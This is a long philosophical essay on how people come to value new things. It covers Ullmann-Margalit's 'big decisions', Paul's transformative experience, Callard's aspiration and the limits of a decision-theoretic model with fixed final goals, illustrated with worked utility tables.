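# How people come to value new things: aspiration, transformative experience and the model of an agent with fixed final goals

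## Final ends and the model of an agent whose goals do not change

People come to care about things that once meant nothing to them. A new parent cares about her child's welfare as much as her own; other people convert to a religion, grow into a profession or acquire a taste for an art. Philosophers ask whether a person can rationally bring about such a change in herself. Psychologists measure how much people's values change over their lives, and decision theorists try to specify what an agent with changing preferences ought to choose. Much of the recent philosophical debate goes back to Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul, who argue that the ordinary theory of rational choice does not cover choices that lead to such changes, and to Agnes Callard, who argues that people can work rationally toward a value they do not yet hold.

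Two cases recur in this debate. In the first, a person with no children is at a point in life where she could have one and is deciding whether to. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses this case to argue that nobody can make the choice rationally by imagining what parenthood would be like. In the second, which is Callard's example, a student who does not care for music takes a music class in order to learn to love it. Her possible reason for enrolling is disputed. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, treats why such a student might take the class separately from why Callard thinks she does.

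### Ends, preferences and utility

A final end is something a person pursues or cares about for its own sake, and not only for what it brings. An instrumental end is something she pursues because it helps her achieve another end. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the standard illustration in the eighteenth century, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If he is then asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If he is asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume added that this chain of reasons cannot go on forever.

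A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. Hume's man might also want his health because his work requires it, and a parent can love her daughter for her own sake while hoping for some company in old age. A person may have many final ends, including some that matter little to them, since "final" here does not mean "most important".

Decision theorists start from preferences. An agent prefers A to B when she takes A to be more desirable. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), set out two conditions on a preference ordering. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. Someone who violates transitivity by preferring B to A,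 C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with what she had at the start but less money. When both conditions hold and the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent the ordering by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers.

To handle risk, the numbers must also reflect how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, which we can measure using gambles. Suppose, for now, that the student cares only about her marks. In the music class she has a 60 per cent chance of a top mark and a 40 per cent chance of a poor one. In a programming class she is certain to get a middling mark. Let the top mark have a utility of 1 and the poor mark 0. If she would be indifferent between the middling mark and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the top mark and a 25 per cent chance of the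 poor one, the middling mark has a utility of 0.75.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the music class that is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The programming class has an expected utility of 0.75, so she should learn to program.

Suppose the music class would leave her loving music whatever mark she got, and that the person she would become ranks the same three outcomes. She now puts programming last, because on that path she never comes to love music. She considers a poor mark in music nearly as good as a top one.

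| Outcome | Utility while she cares only about marks | Utility once she loves music |
|---|---|---|
| Music class, top mark (60%) | 1 | 1 |
| Music class, poor mark (40%) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Programming class, middling mark (certain) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the music class | 0.6 | 0.92 |

If the student uses her later utilities, the music class scores 0.92 and the alternative scores 0. The probabilities and arithmetic are the same for both columns of utilities, and the formula doesn't determine which column she should use on the day she enrols.

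She also cannot settle the matter by averaging the columns without some further assumption. Steele and Stefánsson explain that the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so one person's utilities are not comparable with another's. The same problem arises in comparing a student's utilities in September with her utilities in June.

### Three things "fixed" can mean

In the fixed-goal model, an agent's final ends never change, and it judges every option by them, including options that would change the agent itself. Its utility function ranks ultimate outcomes by how well they serve those ends. The agent values everything else, from choosing a class to having a child, according to the outcomes it is likely to produce.

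Expected utility theory does not by itself require an agent's goals to stay fixed. It requires coherence among the agent's attitudes, and Steele and Stefánsson call it a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. An agent could be coherent on Monday with one set of ends and coherent on Friday with another. People introduce the assumption of fixed goals when they apply the theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that the usual methods in research on building AI systems that serve human wishes treat a person's preferences as static. They also object that expected utility theory gives no account of how reasons shape preferences.

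That second complaint is about something other than constancy, and the word "fixed" tends to run the two together with a third idea. To call an agent's final ends fixed may mean:

- that they are constant, so that the agent has the same final ends at every time;
- that they are closed to reasoning, so that the agent can reason about how to achieve them but never its way into or out of them;
- that the present ones are the standard, so that the agent judges any prospective change in its ends by the ends it has now.

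These claims are independent. If a head injury makes a gentle man cruel, his ends have changed, but not through reasoning. The third claim can also hold where the first fails, as in the story of Ulysses, which decision theorists use as a textbook problem. Ulysses must sail past the sirens and knows that their song will make him want to stay on their island forever. He treats this change in his preferences as one more fact about the voyage, and has himself tied to the mast because he currently prefers a humiliating trip home to a life with the sirens.

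### Aristotle and Hume on reasoning about ends

In *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that we deliberate about how to achieve ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and looks for the easiest and best way to achieve it, working backwards until he reaches something he can do himself. If he finds that a step is impossible, for example because he needs money and cannot get it, he gives up the search.

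Many scholars have doubted that Aristotle literally meant that we do not deliberate about ends. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is closer to "things toward ends", and on a popular reading those things include working out what the end consists in. Somebody who wants to live well could then deliberate about whether music belongs in such a life. Scholars also point out that the doctor presumably once deliberated about becoming a doctor. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, rejects the popular reading and argues that Aristotle meant what he wrote. On her account, he saw deliberation as only the part of reasoning that deals with practical matters in our own power. Our ends are not in our power because nature sets them, but we can still examine and define them by other kinds of thought. Neither reading supports the claim that ends are closed to reasoning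 altogether.

Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and emotions generally. He thought we can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads us to choose means that will not produce what we want. For example, if I long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, I stop longing for it once you convince me that it is not. Without such a mistake, a passion is not contrary to reason, even if a man prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

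Hume thought that passions come and go, and denied only that reason by itself produces or defeats them. So his argument supports the claim that reasoning alone cannot change final ends, but not the claim that they never change.

Modern decision theory has adopted much of this picture, including its oddities. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper gives the example of a person whose end is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. Piper argues that most of us would call that end irrational, but a theory that equates rationality with maximizing utility cannot explain why, and must count the man as rational as long as he pursues his end efficiently.

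### Where the two cases cause trouble

These cases pose a clear difficulty for a model in which an agent's final ends stay constant. A prospective parent has no particular child to care about before the birth, but afterwards she cares about her child for its own sake. Paul describes becoming a parent as an experience that may replace a person's core preferences with very different ones. Similarly, if the music class succeeds, the student ends up listening to music for its own sake.

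A defender of constancy can reply that the final end was always something broader. Perhaps the parent wanted a fulfilling life all along and the child is her way of getting one. Many prospective parents do talk like that, and Hume's own chains of questions end in pleasure and pain. This reply has two problems. First, if the child were only a means to fulfilment, a parent ought to be willing to exchange it for anything equally fulfilling, and a parent who was willing would be strange. Second, if the final end is vague enough, no change in what a person cares about could ever be evidence against constancy. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a similar worry about expected utility theory, that suitably redescribing the options can make almost any preference look rational, so the theory rules out little.

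The student is a harder case than the parent for the claim that people cannot reason about their final ends. Pregnancy, birth and caring for a newborn may change a parent greatly, whatever she thought beforehand. The student's change depends on what she does. She enrols, listens, practises and corrects herself, and she seems to do all this for a reason. A Humean can explain it in two ways. Either she is pursuing something she already values, such as good marks or a reputation for being cultivated, or her eventual love of music is something that happens to her. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that these cannot be the only two options. Callard uses "self-cultivation" for becoming a more coherent version of the person one already was, and "aspiration" for acquiring new values by one's own work. If Callard is right, a person can reason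 toward a final end that she does not yet have.

Judging a choice by the agent's present ends raises the problem shown in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people normally make decisions using their own values, and a choice like parenthood upsets this procedure because the experience may change those values. Someone who now puts her career first may, as a mother, rank it well below her daughter. She could still choose to have a child under this standard, since she may already want one very much, but the concerns she would acquire count only as far as she already cares about them. The problem is worse for the student, because only her present feeling for music counts and she has so little of it.

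A person facing a change in her values should not simply use her later preferences to decide. Ulysses on the island would have been glad that he stayed, so a rule of deferring to the later self would have sent him there. A rule of protecting present ends against every change would have kept him away, but it would also keep people from becoming parents or learning to love music. Neither rule distinguishes changes that a person has reason to welcome from those she has reason to resist.

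One example of a person who reasons her way to a new final end is enough to show that reasoning can sometimes change final ends. But the argument depends on having described her correctly, and it cannot show how common such people are. Studies of people can show how often values change, in which direction, and whether the change began before or after a particular event. It is harder to use them to distinguish final ends from instrumental ones, because a respondent who rates family as "very important" has not told the researcher why. Ratings also cannot show whether a change was rational. Formal models, such as one by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves, show which assumptions are consistent and what follows from them. If a model with a constant final end reproduced the student's behaviour, it would prove that her behaviour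 is compatible with having such an end, but not that she has one.

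## Argument from cases: Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) suggests that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, while very small and very big ones need separate treatment. It compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects, while physicists need other theories for the inside of an atom and for the universe at large. Her earlier essay *Opting*, written for the 1984–85 yearbook of an institute for advanced study in Berlin, already contains this comparison and much of the argument.

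By a small decision she means one in which the chooser is exactly indifferent between the options. Suppose someone offers you a sweet from a bowl of identical ones. You want a sweet, but have no reason to take one rather than another. If choosing means acting on a reason, you can only pick a sweet, not choose one. Ullmann-Margalit and the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser introduced this distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recounts three kinds of case in which they thought it rational to pick. The options may be alike, as with cans on a supermarket shelf. They may only look alike, as with two doors, one of which hides a treasure. Or comparing them may be more trouble than it is worth, as when a traveller books a decent hotel without studying the others. Near the end of *Picking and Choosing*, they speculated that picking, rather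 than choosing, might also underlie what makes us who we are.

### What makes a decision big

A big decision, or a case of "opting", changes the chooser's core beliefs and desires fairly abruptly, and it is irrevocable. The chooser knows that the decision will change her and that she can't undo it, and she believes that she has at least two real alternatives. The option she rejects continues to matter to her, and she may go on measuring her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a physicist. She leaves out decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war, and upheavals that nobody chose, such as a death in the family.

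People can take back many of their decisions by apologizing or paying compensation. After opting, going back is either impossible or far too burdensome. Ullmann-Margalit adds a conceptual reason why it may be impossible. If the choice has changed a person's core, she is no longer the person who left her old house and job, even if she returns to them.

### Why neither self can settle the choice

Ullmann-Margalit takes the usual account of rational choice from the social theorist Jon Elster. On this account, a person acts rationally if her action is the best way to satisfy her desires, given what she believes on the evidence, and if her beliefs and desires are consistent. Ullmann-Margalit imagines a conscientious person who fully meets this standard. She gathers the facts, considers what she may be like in future, and chooses the option that seems best to her at the time. Some time later, she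 has different core beliefs and desires. Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires we use to assess what it is rational for a person to do her "rationality base", and this person now has a different one. She may be as consistent as before and still think she chose badly.

A decision theorist could answer that people change their minds all the time and that the theory allows for this. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how, in what he called "probability kinematics". Suppose a woman thinks that after having a child she has an 80 per cent chance of staying in her job if her mother moves nearby, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. She thinks her mother is as likely to move as not, so her overall chance of staying in the job is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If her mother then starts looking at flats, and the woman raises the probability of the move to 90 per cent, the overall chance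 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. She can calculate the new figure from the change in one belief because the 80 and 30 per cent estimates have stayed the same.

On Ullmann-Margalit's view, opting would also change the 80 and the 30. She compares it to a gestalt switch, as when someone sees a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. So many of the person's probabilities and desires change at once, along with what she notices and treats as evidence, that she cannot calculate the new set from the old. She may keep general principles such as maximizing expected utility, but she applies them to different inputs. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes from the 2006 article, Ullmann-Margalit says that the chooser is uncertain about her future personality rather than the future state of the world. She calls opting "a gamble on one's future self".

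The argument conflates two problems, the conflict between the chooser's earlier and later standards and the chooser's ignorance of what the later standards will be. Paul's later argument centers on a related kind of ignorance, about what an experience will be like. But the standards can conflict even when the chooser predicts them correctly, as in a story Ullmann-Margalit tells in a footnote.

### The man who feared becoming boring

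A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. In the end he had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy.

Before the birth, he preferred his own way of life to his friends'. He also had a second-order preference (a preference about his own preferences) not to become someone who liked living as they did. Afterwards he liked living that way, and he seems to have approved of himself for liking it. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he opted rightly. His second-order preferences can't settle this, because they changed too. She also asks who is putting the question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

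His happiness doesn't settle the question, because he might have been equally happy without a child, feeling sorry for his friends. In *What Will Be Best for Me*, Baumann (2018) discusses a woman called Simone, who will be glad of her choice whether or not she has a child. Baumann sets aside her present preferences because she is choosing on behalf of her future self. This removes the conflict between old and new preferences, but Simone still can't decide, because her two possible future selves disagree. She can't decide by comparing how satisfied each self would be, either. If we score each self's favourite outcome 1 and its least favourite 0, both selves score 1 for the life they have, but they tie only because of how we set up the scales, as with the music student's two sets of utilities.

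The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once wrote with Ullmann-Margalit about strategies for avoiding hard choices, thinks we should stop looking to preferences when making big decisions. In *Deciding to Opt*, Sunstein (2023) proposes that people ask instead what would make their lives better. He mentions pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness", meaning a variety of experiences and perspectives, including some that challenge one's values. In an interview on the podcast *Rational Reminder*, he rejects the view that people cannot work such choices out. One person may expect a child to give her life more meaning, while another may expect a child to leave him struggling for money and with less time for his friends and work. Sunstein thinks both can decide rationally, and he favours maximizing even in decisions like these.

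Welfare would give the old self and the new self a common standard if they agreed about what welfare is, but the man in the footnote might well have valued richness most before he had a child and purpose most afterwards. Sunstein concedes that the right conception of welfare may be hard to find, and Baumann argues that switching from preferences to happiness does not help, since judgements of happiness depend on the range of a person's experience and on her standards. Sunstein himself does not always use welfare as the standard. In the interview he defends a friend who left banking to become a professional athlete, and calls the move maximizing because of what the friend cared about when he made it, which is the old self's standard.

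Sunstein could reply that one life may be better than another, whatever either self thinks. The man would then have faced a hard question that had an answer. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, allows for this reply. She argues that Ullmann-Margalit's cases do not threaten standard approaches to rational choice, by which she means any theory on which the value of the options, or the reasons for them, determines what it is rational to choose. If the value of parenthood does not depend on what the man prefers, he can be wrong about it both before and after the birth. Ullmann-Margalit's argument is much stronger against a theory on which the rational choice is the one that best satisfies the chooser's desires, which is the theory she describes and the one economists mostly use.

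### Opting, converting and drifting

Converts also change their lives at the core and seldom go back, but they typically see only one viable option. They also condemn their former lives, whereas someone who has opted may look back on the rejected path with regret or respect. St Paul is the standard example of a convert. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that causes and motives usually explain a conversion, while we expect someone who opts to have reasons. Outward behaviour does not show whether a person has converted or opted. The poet Heinrich Heine and the composer Gustav Mahler both became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and she counts this sort of change as an ordinary decision or, sometimes, a case of opting.

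A drifter knows that she is making decisions but doesn't realize that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up committed to a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it. Her literary example is Effi Briest, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel, who slides into a brief affair with catastrophic results, whereas Anna Karenina opts for her affair.

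Converts and drifters can both come to care about something new for its own sake, but neither chooses to do so. The convert does not think she has a choice, and the drifter makes many choices without considering what they will lead her to care about. That leaves opting, but Ullmann-Margalit's examples of Edward VIII and the Zionist pioneers of the 1920s do not show people choosing new ends. Edward already loved Wallis Simpson, and the pioneers already had an ideal of the people they wanted to become. They gave up some things they cared about for others, and any new ends they acquired came later. A prospective parent with no strong wish for a child is a better example, because she can knowingly take a path on which she will come to love one. But she chooses to have the child and makes no further decision to love it.

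Pascal's wager is a clearer case of choosing in order to acquire an end. Ullmann-Margalit treats it as an attempt to use reasoning to get people to opt for faith. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that an unbeliever has everything to gain and little to lose by believing in God. Since nobody can believe at will, he advised the unbeliever to act like the faithful, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. If this works, the unbeliever may come to love God for God's own sake, but he started because he already wanted eternal happiness for himself. The wager therefore fits a model in which an agent judges every change by its present ends, but not one in which the agent's final ends stay constant.

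The boundary between opting and converting also depends on whether people can criticize their own deepest values. Ben-Menahem quotes Ullmann-Margalit's further argument that we always reason from within some framework, so we cannot have reasons for the framework itself, just as we cannot prove the axioms of a deductive system within that system. Ben-Menahem replies that beliefs and values are nothing like a deductive system. People often begin to doubt a basic commitment when they see what it has led to. Communism is a good test case because Ullmann-Margalit lists departures from it among conversions, while Ben-Menahem offers disillusionment with it as an example of rational criticism from within. A party member who left because of the show trials surely had a reason for leaving, and she didn't need to have a new framework first.

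### James, Sartre and Parfit

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James called an option forced if it cannot be avoided. The choice between going out with your umbrella and going out without it is not forced, because you can stay at home. But a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is certain that she will make a perfect wife faces a forced option, because he loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. James's point makes it harder to escape a big decision by waiting. Baumann suggests that someone whose options in a big decision seem tied might have reason to defer it, in case one turns out to be better. But if Simone is forty-three, deferring is close to choosing not to have a child. James also thought that our passions may decide a forced and important option when the intellect cannot, but only among options that already have some appeal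 for us. He does not explain how someone could be drawn to a life that does not appeal to her.

Jean-Paul Sartre, in his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French in England, but his mother lived only for him. Sartre argued that the student could not settle the question by consulting a moral doctrine or his own feelings. He could know that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. In Ullmann-Margalit's argument, the problem is that the old self has a clear standard and the new self has a different one. The student, by contrast, has not yet ranked his two loyalties, and his decision will help to create a ranking. Chang makes a similar point when she says that making a choice can itself transform a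 person, before the choice has had any consequences.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of the man who asks her as someone else.

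The older landowner may be sane, well informed and pleased with his new opinions, just like the happy father. Yet most readers take the young man's side against him, while few would say that somebody should have protected the childless man from fatherhood. Readers are judging the ends themselves: they think that generosity to the peasants is good and that losing interest in them is a kind of corruption. They can hardly be applying a general rule that favours either the earlier or the later self. Ullmann-Margalit cites Parfit but says that she is concerned with "personality identity" rather than personal identity. On her approach, we need not accept that the young Russian has ceased to exist, because the same man can come to have a different rationality base.

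### Reasonable but not optimal

Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people are irrational when they opt. She points out that a person can act irrationally only if there was a rational way to act. She also distinguishes three senses of "rational" (optimal, reasonable, and merely not mad), and her argument is about optimal choice. In *Opting* she leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, though she suggests one strategy that she thinks people reasonably adopt.

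A modest sense of "reasonable" is easy to defend. A couple who have a baby because they believe newborns sleep through the night are unreasonable by the standards of both their earlier and later selves. So is someone who emigrates without finding out whether she will be allowed to work. But once we rule out such mistakes, the man in the footnote could reasonably have had a child or remained childless, so reasonableness in this sense doesn't help him decide.

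The man's choice about having a child differs from picking between two identical cans in a supermarket. If the shop takes a penny off one can, the shopper has a reason to take it, but offering the man a hundred pounds to have a child would bring him no nearer to a decision. He has no measure by which to judge the two lives equally good. He also differs from the person in front of the two doors, who knows that she wants the treasure but not where it is. The speculation that our deepest choices are really cases of picking therefore stretches the word "picking" a good deal.

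### Can small steps add up to a big decision?

Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never seen can ask to teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family before deciding. By the end, she may no longer feel that she is facing a big decision. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) lists this kind of "reduction" among the ways people cope with hard choices, along with escaping them altogether.

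Sunstein, in *Second-Order Decisions* (2023), recommends small reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected bad consequences. He also observes that someone who takes small steps is in effect delegating the decision to her future self. This is risky in big decisions, because the steps may change the person who will decide. Suppose the academic scores each of four outcomes from 0 to 3, and her scores shift as she spends time abroad.

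| When she judges | Stays at home | One term abroad | One year abroad | Settles abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she goes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| After the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Before she goes, she would refuse the chair if she had to decide at once, because she scores staying at home 2 and settling abroad 1. She scores a term abroad 3, so she goes for a term. After the term she prefers staying for a year to stopping there, by 3 to 2, and after the year she prefers settling to going home, also by 3 to 2. Her preferences are consistent at every point and she takes the option she prefers at each step, but she ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last.

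A series of steps that are each rational enough can therefore lead a person to a change she could not have chosen at the start by her own standards. But this can happen only if she does not see where the steps are leading. If she had known how her scores would shift, she would have treated the term as the beginning of a permanent move, worth 1 to her, and stayed at home. To take the term safely, she would have needed a way to make herself come back, like the document that the young Russian signed.

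How much this counts against the strategy depends on why the scores change. If the academic always wanted good colleagues and learned by working there how good these ones were, her later scores are better-informed judgements by her original standard, and she was right to rely on them. But if she used to care most about living near her parents and, after a year away, cares more about her research, she has no special reason to trust the later scores over the earlier ones. She could still reverse her steps by moving home, but she no longer wants to. She then differs from a drifter mainly in having known from the start that a big decision might lie ahead.

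Most people who change their ends gradually have no such plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, which can begin with a smile, then coffee and dinner. None of these steps is transformative, but decades later the couple may find that their relationship has radically changed them both. Nobody would call them irrational for starting without first evaluating the marriage. Callard objects that the idea of opting compresses a long process into a single moment, and cases like this one support her objection. Parenthood is harder to divide into small steps. Ullmann-Margalit admits that her strategy is not always available, and a couple can look after a nephew for a weekend but cannot have a child of their own temporarily.

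## Argument from cases: Paul on choosing an experience you cannot imagine

A couple cannot try out having a child, so people who wonder what parenthood would be like usually picture themselves with a baby, ask whether they would be happy, and compare that life with the one they have. Paul objects to choosing this way because people cannot know beforehand what some experiences are like, and so cannot tell how much they would value them. Ullmann-Margalit's argument, by contrast, was mainly about how big decisions change people.

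### Mary, the durian and the vampire

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned everything science can teach about colour and the brain. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul sets that dispute aside and uses only the point that Mary could not have known what red looks like before she saw it. She also could not have known whether red would delight or frighten her. Even if someone had assured her that it would be frightening, she would not have known how strong the fear would be.

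Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if having it teaches a person what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting durian, a fruit some people love and others find revolting, is an example, though it hardly ever changes anyone's life. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of self. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways. She thinks the new knowledge produces the personal change, because someone who knows what a thing is like can imagine it properly, and what she then discovers may alter what she cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two changes might also happen together without one causing the other.

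Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, begins with a one-time chance to become a vampire. You would be immortal and very strong, with new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though only from cows and chickens. All your friends have already accepted. They say they would never go back, but that they can't explain why to a human. You cannot imagine life as a vampire, so you cannot use your imagination to compare it with your life now. You also have reason to hesitate over your friends' advice, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

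Paul thinks having a first child is like this. A childless person has never felt attachment to a newborn of her own, or the exhaustion and hormonal changes that come with it. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul adds that the attachment depends on what the particular child is like, and this child does not exist yet.

### The argument in steps

Paul's argument against choosing by imagination has six steps:

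1. In the ordinary way of deciding, a prospective parent compares what her life would be like with a child and what it would be like without one.
2. To decide rationally in this way, she needs at least an approximate value for each of those lives.
3. The value of each life depends largely on what it would be like for her to live it.
4. She cannot know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
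5. So she cannot rationally give a value to life with a child.
6. So she cannot rationally choose in this way, either to have a child or to remain childless.

The cases of Mary and the durian support step 4, and at step 5 a decision theorist lacks an input. Suppose a woman gives her childless life a value of 50. She should have a child if life with one would be worth 80 to her, but not if it would be worth 20. She can use probabilities to handle doubt about whether she will conceive or whether the baby will sleep. But she still needs a value for life with a child, and on Paul's view she has no evidence for any value.

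Rules for deciding without probabilities do not help. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and order the steak. A bolder diner can use "maximax", choosing the option with the best possible outcome, and order the octopus. Both need to know how good a decent steak and a bad octopus would be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, or anything like it cannot apply either rule on the basis of taste. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that such a person could list "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes. Paul replies that the person would also need to know how delicious and how disgusting, and could learn this only by tasting Vegemite.

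Prospective parents know some things about parenthood, such as that it is expensive. But Paul thinks the experience of having a child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. In trivial cases, other considerations can matter more than the experience. For example, someone who has never tasted Vegemite could rationally try it for a large sum of money.

None of the six steps involves a change in preferences. Paul accepts that some people become parents without being personally transformed, and she thinks the argument applies to them too. By itself, the argument is also consistent with the fixed-goal model. For example, a traveller deciding whether to order durian wants a good breakfast both before and after she tastes it. She doesn't know how well the fruit would serve that goal.

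In her Edge talk, Paul makes a separate argument about preferences. She describes someone who is happily child-free and thinks of herself as that sort of person. Suppose all the research, and all her friends, tell her that if she had a child, she would come to rate life as a parent far above the life she has now.

| Preferences used | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 50 | 20 |
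| Those she would have as a parent | 30 | 90 |

This time every number is given, and the question is which row to use, as it was with the music student's two columns. She should remain childless according to her present preferences, but have the child according to her later ones. If she defers to the later ones, Paul says, she does violence to the person she now takes herself to be. Paul often adds that people cannot predict how their preferences will change, which would make the bottom row hard to fill in.

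### Authenticity

Most people who cannot imagine an experience would ask somebody who has had it. Paul considers two women who rely on surveys of other people. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one solely because surveys show that childless people are better off. Anne has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, but she has a child because the surveys in her world favour parents. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because the women's own feelings play no part in them.

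Paul's argument reflects a demand for authenticity. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that for Paul, an authentic chooser works out how much she would value an outcome by simulating it in her mind. If she learned the correct value some other way, her choice might be rational but not authentic. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, gives the example of a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation to gain sight. Telling him that green will be his favourite colour won't teach him what green looks like. He may also lose much of his skill at getting about without sight. Similarly, a woman who has a child may lose income and promotions. Paul thinks people reasonably want to understand what they would be accepting such losses for.

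That is a good reason to want the knowledge, but it does not show that a choice made without it is inauthentic. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish two ways a decision can be "first-personal". A person may decide by imagining an experience from the inside, or she may decide with the aim of satisfying her own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires the second, but that she can use other people's reports to find out what would satisfy her desires. On this view, Anne has learned that she was probably wrong about what would make her happy, and has not ignored her feelings.

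Villiger describes an exception that Paul allows. If science shows with very high accuracy that taking heroin would be bad for someone in the long run, she can authentically refuse it without imagining what it is like. But if very accurate evidence can replace imagination, then the problem with Anne's surveys is that they are not accurate enough, which better surveys could in principle fix.

### Choosing in order to find out

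Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. A prospective parent cannot know whether she would enjoy being a parent, but she may know whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. She can rationally have a child if she does, or remain childless if she would prefer not to find out. McQueen's *Choosing to be changed* applies the idea to Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. Julia does not know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she can know whether she values discoveries of this kind.

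A person who chooses in this way judges the change by a preference she already has. Her curiosity gives her a reason to have the child, and any love for the child comes later, as a result. Like Pascal's unbeliever, she chooses circumstances in which she will probably acquire a new final end, but that end plays no part in her reasoning.

Villiger reports that revelation has found little support. One objection starts from Paul's own claim that the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh its known drawbacks. If so, that quality can presumably outweigh the value of discovery as well. Someone curious about war may find that no amount of discovery makes up for what she saw. Critics also ask what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in how discovery feels, the chooser cannot know it in advance. If it lies elsewhere, such as in having had a wide range of experiences, Paul needs to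 explain why this consideration is enough when she thinks others of the same sort are not.

Revelation is least helpful when both options are transformative. Suppose a woman could either enter a convent or have a child. Both lives would teach her something she cannot now imagine, and both would change her, so a wish to discover who she will become is a reason for either. Paul says that a person in such a case must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but this restates the problem. If the woman says she is more curious about the convent, she will probably explain her curiosity by mentioning the silence or the prayer, and then she is choosing the convent for something that already attracts her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard makes a similar objection, that Paul gives no way of valuing one revelation more than another.

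This difficulty may also affect parenthood, the case Paul uses most. A woman of thirty-five knows what it is like to be childless at her age, but not what it is like at seventy, when her friends are busy with their grandchildren. If being childless at seventy is also a new experience that would change her, then both of her options are transformative, and revelation does not decide between them.

Choices that affect other people raise a different worry. McQueen observes that if a husband asks his wife why she married him, "to find out what it would be like" is not an acceptable answer. Nor would it satisfy a child who asked why her parents had her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in Paul's defence that this objection is moral and would apply equally to any self-interested choice. A man who marries for money also wrongs his wife. That is true, but most people marry or have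 children because they love somebody or want to look after a child, and Paul's appeal to revelation leaves these reasons out.

Parents of a deaf child may have to decide, usually before the child turns three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant, a device that enables some deaf people to hear. McQueen reports the philosopher Shupe's objection that the parents' interest in discovery is irrelevant because the child's experience of the implant matters most. The parents cannot appeal to the child's own wish for discovery either, since a two-year-old has no view about it.

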